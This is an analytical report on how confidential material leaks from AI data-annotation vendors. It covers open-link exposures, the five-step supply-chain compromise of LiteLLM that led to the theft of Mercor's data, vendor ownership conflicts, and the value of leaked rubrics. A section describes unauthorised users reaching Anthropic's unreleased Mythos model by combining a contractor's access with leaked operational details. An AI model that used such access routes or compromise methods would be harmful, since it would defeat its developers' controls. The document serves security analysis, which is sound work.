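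The GSA files were open to everyone inside the organisation, not to the public. Scale's remedy, a ban on public links, doesn't stop a hurried manager from sharing a file with every account the vendor has. If the vendor gives its contractors accounts, that could include tens of thousands of people on short contracts.

### Who read the files

Journalists opened the files that Scale and Surge left public, and so did contractors, for whom the files were written. Competitors could have opened them too, but no published evidence shows that anyone at a rival developer did.

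That absence is weaker evidence than it would be after an ordinary break-in, because an open link may not record who visited. Thousands of people could have had the addresses, and some of them may have also worked for other vendors. A competitor that found the files would have kept quiet. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether Google's manuals reached a rival, and Scale can't assure Google that they didn't unless it has unpublished records. The question no longer matters for Surge's two lists of websites, because Business Insider posted copies of both and any developer can read them.

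It also isn't known who gave the reporters the addresses. The most likely source is a contractor, in which case each exposure took both a manager who left the file open and a worker who told someone. Closing the file stops outsiders from reading everything with just the address, but a worker with access can still copy pages and pass them on. In September 2026, Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels and real user prompts from OpenAI's review project, apparently through somebody with access rather than an open link.

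To protect his sources, Cox quoted none of the prompts. The precaution makes sense if OpenAI can look up which reviewers opened a particular conversation. Access records of this kind would have let Google see who had read its manuals, but a vendor that keeps them can also use them to identify a worker who goes to the press about users' privacy.

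## The theft of Mercor's data and what followed from it

In March 2026, attackers stole data from Mercor without relying on a careless manager or a talkative annotator. They tampered with a free security tool, used it to tamper with a second tool that Mercor had installed, and got into the company's systems that way. Mercor has confirmed that they took annotators' personal information. It is less certain that they also took the developers' confidential material, and the best public clue is an event at Anthropic a few weeks later.

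### From a security scanner to Mercor's systems

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. Programmers usually install it from PyPI, a public store of software written in the language Python. The attack reached Mercor in five steps:

1. A hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security flaws.
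2. LiteLLM's developers ran the tampered Trivy as part of their automated checks, and its hidden code read the passwords they used to publish new versions.
3. The group used those passwords to put two tampered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.
4. On computers that installed either version, more hidden code collected passwords and access keys, including those for cloud storage and databases, and sent them to the attackers.
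5. Someone used stolen credentials to enter Mercor's systems and copy data.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer accept part of the blame (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). They say they had not set their system to use one fixed version of Trivy, so it fetched the tampered one, and that they kept permanent publishing passwords where every automated check could read them. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), written for the security training organisation SANS, relays a report that the intruders' last step was to use a stolen login for Mercor's VPN, the private connection through which staff reach internal systems from outside.

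LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the appearance of the tampered versions of LiteLLM to March 24 at 10:39 UTC. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives March 27 and says one of the lawsuits against Mercor does too. The earlier date must be right, because by March 25 LiteLLM was already posting tools to help customers check their systems. The later date may belong to a different package, Telnyx, whose disclosure Hartman dates to March 27.

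PyPI blocked the tampered versions after about 40 minutes, but that was long enough to do great damage because so many programs install LiteLLM automatically. The Next Web puts its downloads at 97 million a month, which averages about 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been harmless, because a program set to install one particular version keeps getting that version. LiteLLM says this protected customers who ran its official packaged edition.

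In a June 25 letter to the people affected, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor said the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between March 24 and March 30. Mercor does not explain how the tampered code reached it, and it calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy rather than LiteLLM.

Mercor also says in the letter that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but six days isn't very quick against this group. Hartman cites findings by the security firm Wiz that TeamPCP tests stolen credentials and starts exploring the victim's cloud systems within 24 hours of finding ones that work. Whether a faster response would have helped depends on when the download happened, and Mercor gives only the range of dates. Probably nothing could have saved the data if it left on the first day, but if it left on the sixth, Mercor had had several days since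 LiteLLM's first warnings to replace its passwords.

Any developer that installed LiteLLM during those 40 minutes ran the same risk, and Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor differed from most of the others in the data it stored.

### What the thieves took

Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, claimed to have Mercor's data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early April that it was unclear how the gang had got the data, though security researchers thought the gang was working with TeamPCP. Lapsus$ published samples and, according to The Next Web, began auctioning the data. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims.

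An extortion gang has an incentive to exaggerate what it holds, and reports differ on how much data this one claims to have. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan, Hartman and The Next Web all give about four terabytes. The table separates what Mercor has confirmed from what others have alleged, claimed or reported.

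| Who | Contractors' data | Material of Mercor and its clients |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor (confirmed) | Personal information, which the intruder downloaded | Access to some systems; no mention of client files in its letter |
| Contractors (alleged in court) | Data on more than 40,000 people, including recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers | Source code, in line with the gang's claims |
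| Lapsus$ (claimed) | A 211-gigabyte user database; about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents | 939 gigabytes of source code; samples of what looked like Slack messages and internal tickets |
| Press reports (unconfirmed) | Names and Social Security numbers | Clients' datasets; how clients choose data, label it and plan training |

By the gang's own figures, interviews and identity documents made up nearly three quarters of the stolen data by size. Those files are about annotators rather than the work they did for developers, but the thieves could still have taken a lot of that work, because rubrics are short. A million rubrics at five kilobytes each would take up five gigabytes, a little over a tenth of 1 percent of four terabytes, and could easily sit in a storage folder that the gang labelled as something else.

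If Mercor took screenshots of contractors' computers to monitor their work, as the plaintiffs allege, a screenshot taken during a task may show the prompt, the model's answer and part of the guidelines. A developer that has annotators work inside its own software, as Meta did with Sama, keeps its files off the vendor's computers, but it loses some of that protection if the vendor stores screenshots.

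The evidence that the breach exposed client material is weaker than the reports suggest. The Next Web, drawing on an article in Wired, writes that the breach may have exposed developers' criteria for selecting data, their labelling protocols and their training strategies. Later in the article it treats clients' secrets as exposed, though nothing in the article establishes that they were. Nolan describes similar claims as unconfirmed reports circulating online. Mercor's letter can't settle the matter, because it notifies individuals about their own information and would probably omit client files even if they had been stolen. In April the company promised to communicate with its customers directly, so the developers may well know more than they have made public.

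### How Mercor's clients responded

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. A spokesman confirmed the pause and said Meta was investigating, according to *USA* (Bindley, 2026), an excerpt from a Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI also investigated, but it continued its current projects with Mercor, according to The Next Web.

The responses of the other two large clients, Google and Anthropic, are less clear. The Next Web says only that Google "is also understood to be" assessing the damage. The article's opening summary lists Anthropic among the companies that were investigating, but the article later says Anthropic had made no public comment. Anthropic also declined to comment to Bindley.

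Pausing work with Mercor could not recover the stolen files, but it could keep new ones from a vendor that might still be insecure. A developer that believed Mercor had fixed the security flaw would gain little by pausing and would lose data it was counting on, so OpenAI may have taken the theft as seriously as Meta did, even though only Meta paused. Meta could also pause more easily than most developers because it already owned nearly half of Scale AI, a competing vendor. Contractors on Meta's projects presumably lost their hours when the pause began, although they had not caused the theft and their own data may have been stolen.

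### The contractors' lawsuits

Contractors began suing within a day of Mercor's public confirmation. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in the federal court for Northern California in April, all brought by independent contractors who had got work training AI models through Mercor. Later that month, Bindley counted at least seven.

ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes one of the first complaints, which is typical. The plaintiff accuses Mercor of lacking basic security and seeks damages for everyone in the country whose information was stolen, a group she puts at more than 40,000. She filed on April 1, almost three months before Mercor announced the end of its own investigation, so her figure is at best an early estimate.

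Other plaintiffs object to how much Mercor collected in the first place. According to Bindley, they allege that the company:

- monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients;
- used recordings of job interviews to train AI models;
- passed background checks on applicants to its partners, in breach of federal rules;
- trained clients' models on material that other companies may own.

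Mercor replied that it strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". None of these alleged practices depended on the break-in, and a court could find some of them lawful. But the amount of data Mercor collected affects how much damage a thief can do. A vendor has to check that experts are who they claim to be, but it doesn't have to keep every interview video and passport scan afterwards, and any it deletes can't be stolen later.

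If the plaintiffs are right about the last allegation, contractors were bringing their other employers' secrets to AI developers, much as they might have done in OpenAI's project with Handshake. This is the reverse of the leak developers worry about, in which an annotator reveals the developer's own secrets.

Mercor offered the people affected two years of free credit monitoring, which alerts them when something changes in their file at one American credit bureau, TransUnion. The alerts help against a thief who opens a loan with a stolen Social Security number, provided the lender reports to TransUnion. They don't protect against misuse of a person's face or voice. ClaimsHero, a company that recruits people for legal claims and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger, correctly points out that nobody can reset a face or voice like a password.

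ClaimsHero also says that Mercor's agreement with its workers sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. ClaimsHero and its partner law firms are therefore bringing large numbers of individual claims. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, however, announces a proposed class action that Hausfeld and another firm filed in court on April 21.

Contractors could win money through a class action or arbitration, but the public would probably learn less from arbitration. Lawyers in a class action can demand a company's internal records, and some of those records usually end up in open court filings. Arbitration is normally private. The arbitration clause could keep outsiders from finding out what data Mercor stored, how long it kept the data and what it lost. People who hold the public-interest view make a similar point about secrecy in the industry generally.

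### Mercor's business after the theft

The theft lost Mercor one very large client but, judging by the published figures, did little other harm. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, described Meta as lost to the company by July. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, was less definite, writing on July 22 that Meta had not yet resumed work.

The same Chinese article, which relays a financial document obtained by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, more than in all of 2025. Revenue grew quickly even after the theft. In June it reached an annual rate of $2 billion, or about $167 million for the month. If Mercor counts both figures the same way, its revenue from January to May averaged about $89 million a month.

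Investors were not put off either. In July, according to Dina, Mercor was telling them it already had at least one written offer at a $20 billion valuation. It reached that valuation in November.

Mercor is still vulnerable to another theft. About 91 percent of its revenue in the first half came from companies that develop AI models, and it paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to its experts. If OpenAI or Anthropic had followed Meta, the damage could have been severe. Mercor expects developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030 as it sells to more startups and large corporations, and its fundraising documents already listed the bank Citi as a client.

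That would make Mercor less dependent on a few developers, but it could also widen the effects of a future break-in. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) tells prospective customers that AI labs and other businesses will draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure. He presents this as an advantage, and it may improve the data, but a careful customer would want to know how well Mercor separates one client's files from another's.

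Other vendors have probably noticed that a company can suffer a theft like this and double its valuation within about a year of its previous funding round, so the market alone is unlikely to make them spend heavily on security. Developers could make them do so by writing specific requirements into their contracts and being willing to leave a vendor that fails to meet them. Clients can also stop work with a vendor, as Meta did.

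### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their systems before a wider release. A few members of a private online forum also gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

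*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member of the group was an outside contractor for Anthropic and already had some access. The group reportedly also had information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked after hackers took it from Mercor, and used both to guess where to find the model.

Bloomberg reported on April 21 that the group had used the model regularly since then and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through "one of our ...". It did not confirm that the access had happened or that the Mercor data had played a part.

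It is unclear whether the contractor was an annotator. Quiroz-Gutierrez does not describe the person's job, and Anthropic's phrase could refer to an annotation platform or to almost any other supplier's systems. Annotators do test unreleased models for Anthropic, so the contractor could have been one, but outside firms also do many other kinds of work for the company. The case is therefore stronger evidence about contractors' access in general than about annotators' access.

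If Bloomberg's account is accurate, it is the best public evidence that the thieves got confidential client information from Mercor, and it shows that such information can be useful without being training data. A description of how a company usually arranges its systems would not improve anyone's model and would be useless to most people, but someone who already had a contractor's login could use it. Many leaked fragments are probably worth little by themselves, as the low-value view holds, but a developer can't know which other fragments or logins a reader already has.

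The forum's members were using Mythos before April 21, at most three weeks after the intruder's access to Mercor ended on March 30. Guidelines for an old model may lose their value over a year or two, but so soon after the theft, information about a developer's working habits was still useful.

It is uncertain how much the Mercor data contributed. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. If so, someone might have reached the model without Mercor's files. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for that, and the forum was not quite random, since its members included a contractor.

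Using a model without permission is also less serious than stealing its weights, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports only that the group used Mythos. Anthropic can end unauthorized use by closing an account or moving the model, but neither step would stop someone from running a stolen copy.

Developers can do something similar after a theft from a vendor. Although they can't take back what the thieves learned about how they train models, they can change the passwords, names and locations that the stolen files may describe, and check that each contractor's login opens only what that person's job requires. The work is tedious, and a developer has to do more of it than necessary if it doesn't know what its vendor lost. Mercor didn't finish identifying whose personal information was in the stolen data until late June, about two months after Bloomberg reported that strangers were using Mythos.

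## Vendors that serve rival developers, change owners or lose staff

A data vendor learns a lot about its clients' plans by filling their orders. That knowledge can reach a competitor without a break-in or a publicly accessible link, because the largest vendors work for several rival developers at once. A competitor can also buy a share of the vendor or hire its managers. Meta did both in 2025, though there is no public evidence that it learned other developers' secrets as a result.

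### What a month of orders reveals

An order has to state how much data the developer wants, on what subject, by when, and usually what the current model gets wrong. The vendor can't recruit the right people without knowing this. Suppose an imaginary developer places four orders in one month:

| Order | Compared with earlier months | What the vendor could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rubrics for tax and audit work, written by accountants | Ten times as many | The developer is building an agent for accounting firms |
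| 2,000 spoken conversations in Japanese | First order of this kind | It plans a voice product for Japan |
| 800 health questions that the model still fails, half of them about drug interactions | About the same | Its model still can't reliably answer the ibuprofen question, despite earlier purchases |
| 40 red-teamers for two weeks, starting on the 20th of next month | First since the spring | A new version is nearly ready, and a release may follow within weeks |

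The vendor can also learn from the cost of an order. According to a Reuters report published by Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), one annotation could cost as much as $100. At that price the accounting order would cost $500,000, which suggests that the client is doing more than a passing experiment. If another client ordered 5,000 accounting rubrics from the same vendor three months earlier, the vendor also knows roughly which client is ahead.

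Some of these guesses will be wrong. The developer may drop the accounting agent, or the Japanese order may be new only to this vendor because another firm handled the earlier ones. But even salespeople, recruiters and accounts staff who never open a task can make such guesses, and software that keeps prompts and outputs on the developer's own servers does nothing to prevent this.

### Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale AI

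In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, valuing the company at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work, and a few other employees went with him.

Google was Scale's largest customer. According to Reuters' sources, it spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17 percent of Scale's $870 million in revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, Google was talking to Scale's competitors about taking over much of that work, and it wanted to end all its key contracts with Scale. Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and xAI was looking to leave.

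OpenAI's reaction is less clear. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had decided several months before the deal to pull back from Scale, and that it spent far less with Scale than Google did. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, signalled right after the announcement that the company would keep working with Scale, but Fortune (2025) reported on June 19 that it was phasing the work out.

None of these clients told Reuters why it was leaving. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment, and xAI did not respond. The usual explanation comes from five unnamed sources, who said Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and product plans. The fear was reasonable, because clients often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on.

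Still, Google's departure is weaker evidence of alarm than the $200 million makes it seem. Google had been looking for additional vendors for more than a year, and two of the sources said the contracts allowed a quick exit. Most of the people who spoke on the record were Scale's competitors, who stood to gain. The head of Turing, another vendor, said neutrality was "no longer optional", and the head of Handshake said demand had tripled overnight.

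Scale replied that it was committed to protecting customer data. Newsio's *Scale AI not ‘winding down’ following Meta deal* (2025) reports that Meta's stake came without voting power. In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said of Meta, "There's no preferential access that they have to anything." He said Meta had been a customer since 2019 and Scale would support it like any other customer.

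Droege could make promises about Scale's future conduct, but he could not control what Wang and his departing colleagues already knew. A chief executive can remember which subjects a big client is spending money on without copying any files. Any confidentiality agreements they had signed would presumably still bind them, but Google would have great trouble detecting a breach, because a remark in a planning meeting leaves no record that Google could inspect. That same summer, reporters found that anyone with the link could open Scale's confidential manuals for Google, which probably made matters worse.

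No published evidence shows that Meta obtained or misused another client's information through the deal. That is only mildly reassuring, because such misuse would look like ordinary product planning to outsiders.

Scale kept some developers as clients. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Nvidia Weighs Investment in Round Valuing Mercor at $20 Billion* named it as one of Nvidia's data suppliers. Scale AI (2026) claimed that its data business and its applications business, which sells AI software to companies and governments, were both gaining customers. According to The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO*, applications are on track to overtake data within 18 months. The new chief executive, Francis deSouza, is a former Google Cloud executive. Google had left Scale as a client over Scale's ties to Meta.

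### Investors, mergers and closures in 2026

Nvidia makes chips and also develops the Nemotron family of open models. It paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, and in November Foody named it among the investors in Mercor's latest funding round. Nvidia is therefore another developer that has invested in a vendor serving its competitors.

There have been no reports of clients leaving this time, probably in large part because Nvidia's stake is smaller. The entire round was $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, so even if Nvidia had supplied all the money, it would own less than 4 percent of Mercor. Mercor's chief executive also stayed in his job.

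A small shareholder can still learn a lot if the vendor sends it detailed accounts. A list of revenue by customer would show how much each developer was ordering. Mercor has not published what its investors receive, so a developer negotiating a contract would benefit from asking. Hovde's proposal to screen foreign investors would not have applied to either deal, since Meta and Nvidia are American.

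Mergers create a similar problem. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Dina raises a conflict of interest, because Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before his company bought it. Clients have a more practical concern, because Mercor may inherit Deeptune's records. A developer that had deliberately split its orders between the two would now be dealing with one company.

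A vendor can also close. Sama announced in November 2026 that it was winding down and liquidating its assets. It probably holds little of Meta's material, because the work took place in Meta's own software. If a vendor hosts the tasks on its own servers, the developer needs a contract that requires the vendor to delete the developer's files before anyone sells the servers or the company.

### Scale's suit against Mercor

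On September 3, 2025, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, its own former head of engagement management, in federal court in San Francisco. Claims Journal (2025) carries a Bloomberg report on the complaint. Scale alleges that Ling:

- downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other confidential files to a personal Google Drive while in touch with Mercor;
- met Foody while still working for Scale;
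- contacted one of Scale's large customers on Mercor's behalf before he had left.

Scale did not name the customer, but said that a significant share of the files concerned that customer and that Ling was now working on the customer's account at Mercor. Law360's case page, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), quotes Scale as saying that the documents "amount to a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale."

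Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said the company had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in its trade secrets. He said Ling had told Mercor that he had old documents in a personal drive, and that Mercor had never accessed them. Six days before the statement, Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files or to settle the matter another way. Destroying the files would have kept Mercor from using them, but it might also have erased evidence of what Ling took and when.

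The case has had no publicly reported ruling, settlement or dismissal in the 15 months since, so Scale's account remains an allegation.

A judge in the same city has since dismissed a comparable suit between two developers, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Scale alleges that Ling met Mercor's chief executive and did sales work for Mercor before leaving Scale. These allegations are more direct than xAI's, but Scale may not be able to prove them.

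American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. If any of the copied files were among those Scale had left open to anyone with the link, Mercor could argue that Scale had not taken such steps.

Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to trade secret suits like these because they compete fiercely for engineers and because other intellectual property law gives AI technology relatively little protection. But a suit between two vendors is a poor remedy for the developer whose plans are in the files. Scale is suing to protect its own business, and its customer has no control over the case and may even have been happy to follow Ling to Mercor.

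Ling was a client manager and Wang was a chief executive, so the stricter NDAs and monitoring that developers impose on annotators would not have changed what either man knew.

### Separate teams and information barriers

Law firms and banks that serve competing clients use information barriers, which are rules and access controls that keep one client's matters from the staff who work for another. A data vendor can do the same by giving each large client its own project managers and storage, restricting files to that team, and making managers wait some months before moving to a competitor's account. The vendor could also bill under codenames, so most of the accounting staff wouldn't know which client was buying what.

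董 reports in *英伟达拟入股AI数据供应商Mercor，后者估值达200亿美元* that several Mercor employees work almost entirely for Nvidia, so Mercor already has something like a dedicated team. The article presents this as a sign of how fast the business is growing and doesn't say whether those employees are cut off from other clients' projects.

Barriers work better for files than for senior staff. Whoever allocates scarce specialists such as radiologists needs to see every client's orders. Recruiters also learn a lot, because two developers that want the same accountants in the same week are probably building similar products. A barrier would not have worked for Wang, because running Scale required him to know about all its large clients.

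Clients also benefit from some of the knowledge that crosses between projects. Foody tells prospective customers about working for both AI labs and other businesses, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." If a vendor discovers on one project that accountants grade tax answers consistently only when the rubric states the tax year, it will use that lesson on the next. The first client paid for the discovery, but it is hard to call it a secret, and a vendor that forgot everything between projects would be worth much less. A contract can more easily forbid the vendor to reuse a client's tasks, rubrics or order history than to apply such general lessons.

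No vendor has published an independent test of its barriers, so outsiders can't tell how well they work. Droege's assurance about Meta may have been true, but Google had to either accept it on trust or stop using the vendor.

### One vendor, several or none

An exclusive vendor has no competing client to favour, but it has to keep enough experts for one developer's changing needs, and the developer pays for those who sit idle. The vendor also becomes hard to replace. Few developers could keep a vendor of Mercor's size busy on their own, so exclusivity makes more sense for a small, sensitive project, such as attacking the safeguards of an unreleased model, than for all of a developer's data.

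Most large developers seem to prefer several vendors. OpenAI described Scale as one of many, and Nvidia uses Mercor, Turing and Scale alongside an in-house data team. Each vendor then sees only part of the plan, and the developer can leave one without stopping work. The drawback is that there are more places for something to leak. If each of *n* vendors has the same independent chance *p* of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one is:

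P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each vendor has a 5 percent chance of a leak in a given year, using four vendors instead of one raises the developer's chance of a leak from 5 percent to about 19 percent. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real risk. If each of the four holds a quarter of the material, the average amount lost per year stays the same, but leaks are smaller and more frequent. Splitting the material is better for the developer if a complete archive is worth more than four times as much as a quarter of one, which is likely if, as Buteau argues, the value lies in how the whole operation fits together.

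Using four vendors instead of one nearly quadruples the chance of a leak for anything that all four need in full, such as the developer's safety guidelines. A developer that uses several vendors should therefore divide the work by subject and give each vendor only the instructions for its part. The vendors' risks also aren't fully independent, because they use much of the same software. The tampered tool that let intruders into Mercor could have let them into several vendors in the same week.

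Changing vendors also spreads information. To move its work from Scale, Google had to tell several other companies what it needed, and Scale's managers still knew what they had learned.

The remaining option is to employ annotators directly. Foody told Reuters in 2025 that many AI labs wanted to do this to keep their data secure, though Mercor had an interest in saying so because it sells recruiting technology for this purpose. Direct employment keeps the data away from a vendor's managers and owners. But a developer may need 200 tax accountants for six weeks and then none, and vendors exist to meet that kind of demand. Employees also change jobs, as xAI's dispute over its former engineer shows.

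Developers can combine these arrangements by keeping the most revealing work in-house and buying the rest from several vendors. Some can also buy less by generating training data with AI. 董 cites a person who worked on Nemotron as saying that Nvidia, like many developers, relies heavily on such data. A vendor doesn't see the data a developer generates itself, so it learns less about the developer's plans. What the developer still orders may be revealing, since it has most reason to pay for human experts where its own models can't yet produce good enough data.

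## What leaked annotation material is worth to competitors and attackers

Nobody has shown publicly what stolen annotation files did for a competitor's model. Any estimate of their value has to start from the price a thief asked, the cost of making them, or experiments in which researchers trained models on similar data. People who see leaks as a serious security problem usually stress the cost of making the files, which is very large. Those who think the files are worth little reply that a competitor can get something about as good elsewhere. If they are right, the owner's spending is a poor measure of what the files are worth to anyone else.

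### The asking price for Mercor's data

The gang that claimed to hold Mercor's files allegedly offered them for $1 million. The offer was nonexclusive, so the gang could sell the same files again. Kannegieter presents the price as a bargain because Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce its data.

Later figures make the price look even lower relative to what Mercor paid its experts. The accounts that 茄子 relayed for the first half of 2026 imply that this pay was about $2.3 million a day. The price would equal six hours' pay at the Star's figure of more than $4 million a day. Kannegieter's number best fits a theft in March.

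These comparisons all overstate what a buyer would get. The pay covers every project Mercor ran, and Kannegieter says only that it may far exceed the price if the files cover a substantial share of projects. The gang said most of the four terabytes was interviews and identity documents. Mercor's clients also ordered the data to fix weaknesses in their own models, which another developer's model may not share.

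The asking price isn't a good guide to the data's value either. Buyers of stolen files can't inspect them properly or complain afterwards, risk prosecution, and know that competitors may get the same files. These drawbacks would lower the price of even very useful data. For a large developer, $1 million would be a minor expense. Hovde estimated in 2025 that each leading lab spent roughly $1 billion a year on annotation, or about $1 million every nine hours. A developer that turned the offer down probably worried more about getting caught, or about what was really in the files, than about the price.

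It isn't known whether anyone bought the data. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* notes that the auction listing disappeared from the gang's site and suggests a sale as one possible explanation.

### Guidelines and project lists

Developers already publish much of what annotation guidelines contain. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude also explains the reasons. A competitor can copy their rules about honesty, tone or refusals for free. Guidelines for a particular project are narrower and more practical. Google's leaked Bard manuals, for example, specified which faults contractors should correct. A competitor could use them to identify Bard's weaknesses, but only until Google fixed the faults or replaced the model.

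Google's experience with its search engine suggests that most annotation guidelines are worth little more to a competitor than the few weeks of staff time it would take to write its own. Google has long paid outside raters to judge search results using a thick manual. Versions of the manual leaked repeatedly, and Google published it in full in 2015. Google has kept publishing updates, and its search engine is still by far the most used, so secrecy about the manual can't have been what held competitors back. The comparison isn't exact, because Google uses these ratings to check changes to its search engine, while a chatbot's guidelines shape the data it learns from.

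A list of the projects a developer has ordered costs nothing to make, since it is a by-product of ordering data, and nobody sells it openly. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) argues that training data reveals "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it" and where American AI is heading. Fenkell works for Scale AI, which refuses to sell to Chinese labs and would benefit if customers avoided vendors that do, but the argument is sound. A competitor that knew another developer had ordered thousands of accounting tasks could start on its own accounting agent months before the other developer's launch revealed the plan. It might learn even more from the projects the developer abandoned, because it could avoid repeating the same mistakes. But the competitor would still have to do the work, and most of the list would lose its value once the product was released.

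### Rubrics and experts' answers

The most useful experiment on rubrics comes from *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Anisha Gunjal and six colleagues at Scale AI. They trained several versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with medical conversations from HealthBench, which OpenAI published as a test of 5,000 conversations with physician-written rubrics. The researchers used about 3,500 of the conversations to make rubrics for training and kept 1,000 others for grading.

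| What the model learned from | Score on the 1,000 other conversations |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, which it imitated | 20.4% |
| An overall mark from an AI judge | 23.9% |
| An overall mark from a judge that had a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

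A competitor that has only the questions can have an AI model write the rubrics and reach 32.0 percent. The physicians' rubrics would add 2.8 points. If the competitor also has good answers, the physicians' rubrics add nothing, because the model-written ones do at least as well. The answers are valuable even though imitating them gave the worst result in the table, because having a model use them to write rubrics gave the best result.

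This is good evidence that leaked annotation material has little value, at least in medicine. If an AI model can turn one good answer into a rubric for a few cents, a stolen rubric saves very little for a competitor that already has the answer. The evidence also comes from a company that sells human data and had no obvious reason to play down the value of physicians' rubrics.

But medicine is an easy case for an AI model, because people have written so much about it. Kannegieter's argument concerns fields where much less has been written. A model can probably list what a good answer about ibuprofen should mention, but it may not know what an experienced lawyer looks for in an unusual loan agreement. Gunjal and her colleagues also found that rubrics specific to each question worked better than one generic checklist, so somebody has to supply that detail. Their model was also small, and a stronger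 one might gain more or less from the same rubrics.

Later work has widened the range of tasks for which a stolen rubric could be useful. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that rubrics help even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, because they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues apply rubrics guided by subject experts to AI agents.

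### How little data is enough

Tests by Mercor suggest that a fairly small part of a project's data can be enough to improve a model, which weakens the view that leaks have low value partly because most contain only a small part of a project. In January, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 examples had nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's own test of office work in banking, consulting and law. The share of corporate law tasks that the model solved at the first attempt tripled.

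In September, Mercor (2026) described a larger run in which it trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B on 1,928 expert-created tasks. The share of the 480 test tasks that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, or from about 77 tasks to about 131.

Mercor sells this data and made both the training tasks and the test, so part of the gain may come from the model getting used to Mercor's style of task. A result from Surge AI makes it less likely that this explains the whole gain. Surge trained another open model on office tasks that involved no programming, and the model also improved on programming tests that the data wasn't designed for. Surge is a vendor too, and no independent group has repeated either experiment.

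If these results are roughly right, a couple of thousand complete tasks would be valuable to a thief, even if they are a tiny fraction of what a vendor stores. A worker's screenshots would be worth less. If each of the 1,928 tasks contributed equally to Mercor's gain, 20 tasks would add about a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than one extra test task solved. A screenshot of an agent task also leaves out the files and simulated software that the agent needs to practise on.

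A Chinese developer could also commission 1,928 tasks of its own. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan for a task that can take hours. At the top rate, the workers' pay would total about $140,000. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that vendors charge around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete piece of office work. At that price the set would cost about $2.8 million, which a large developer could still afford. The first figure is much lower because it excludes recruiting, checking and building the software, and the tasks may not be comparable.

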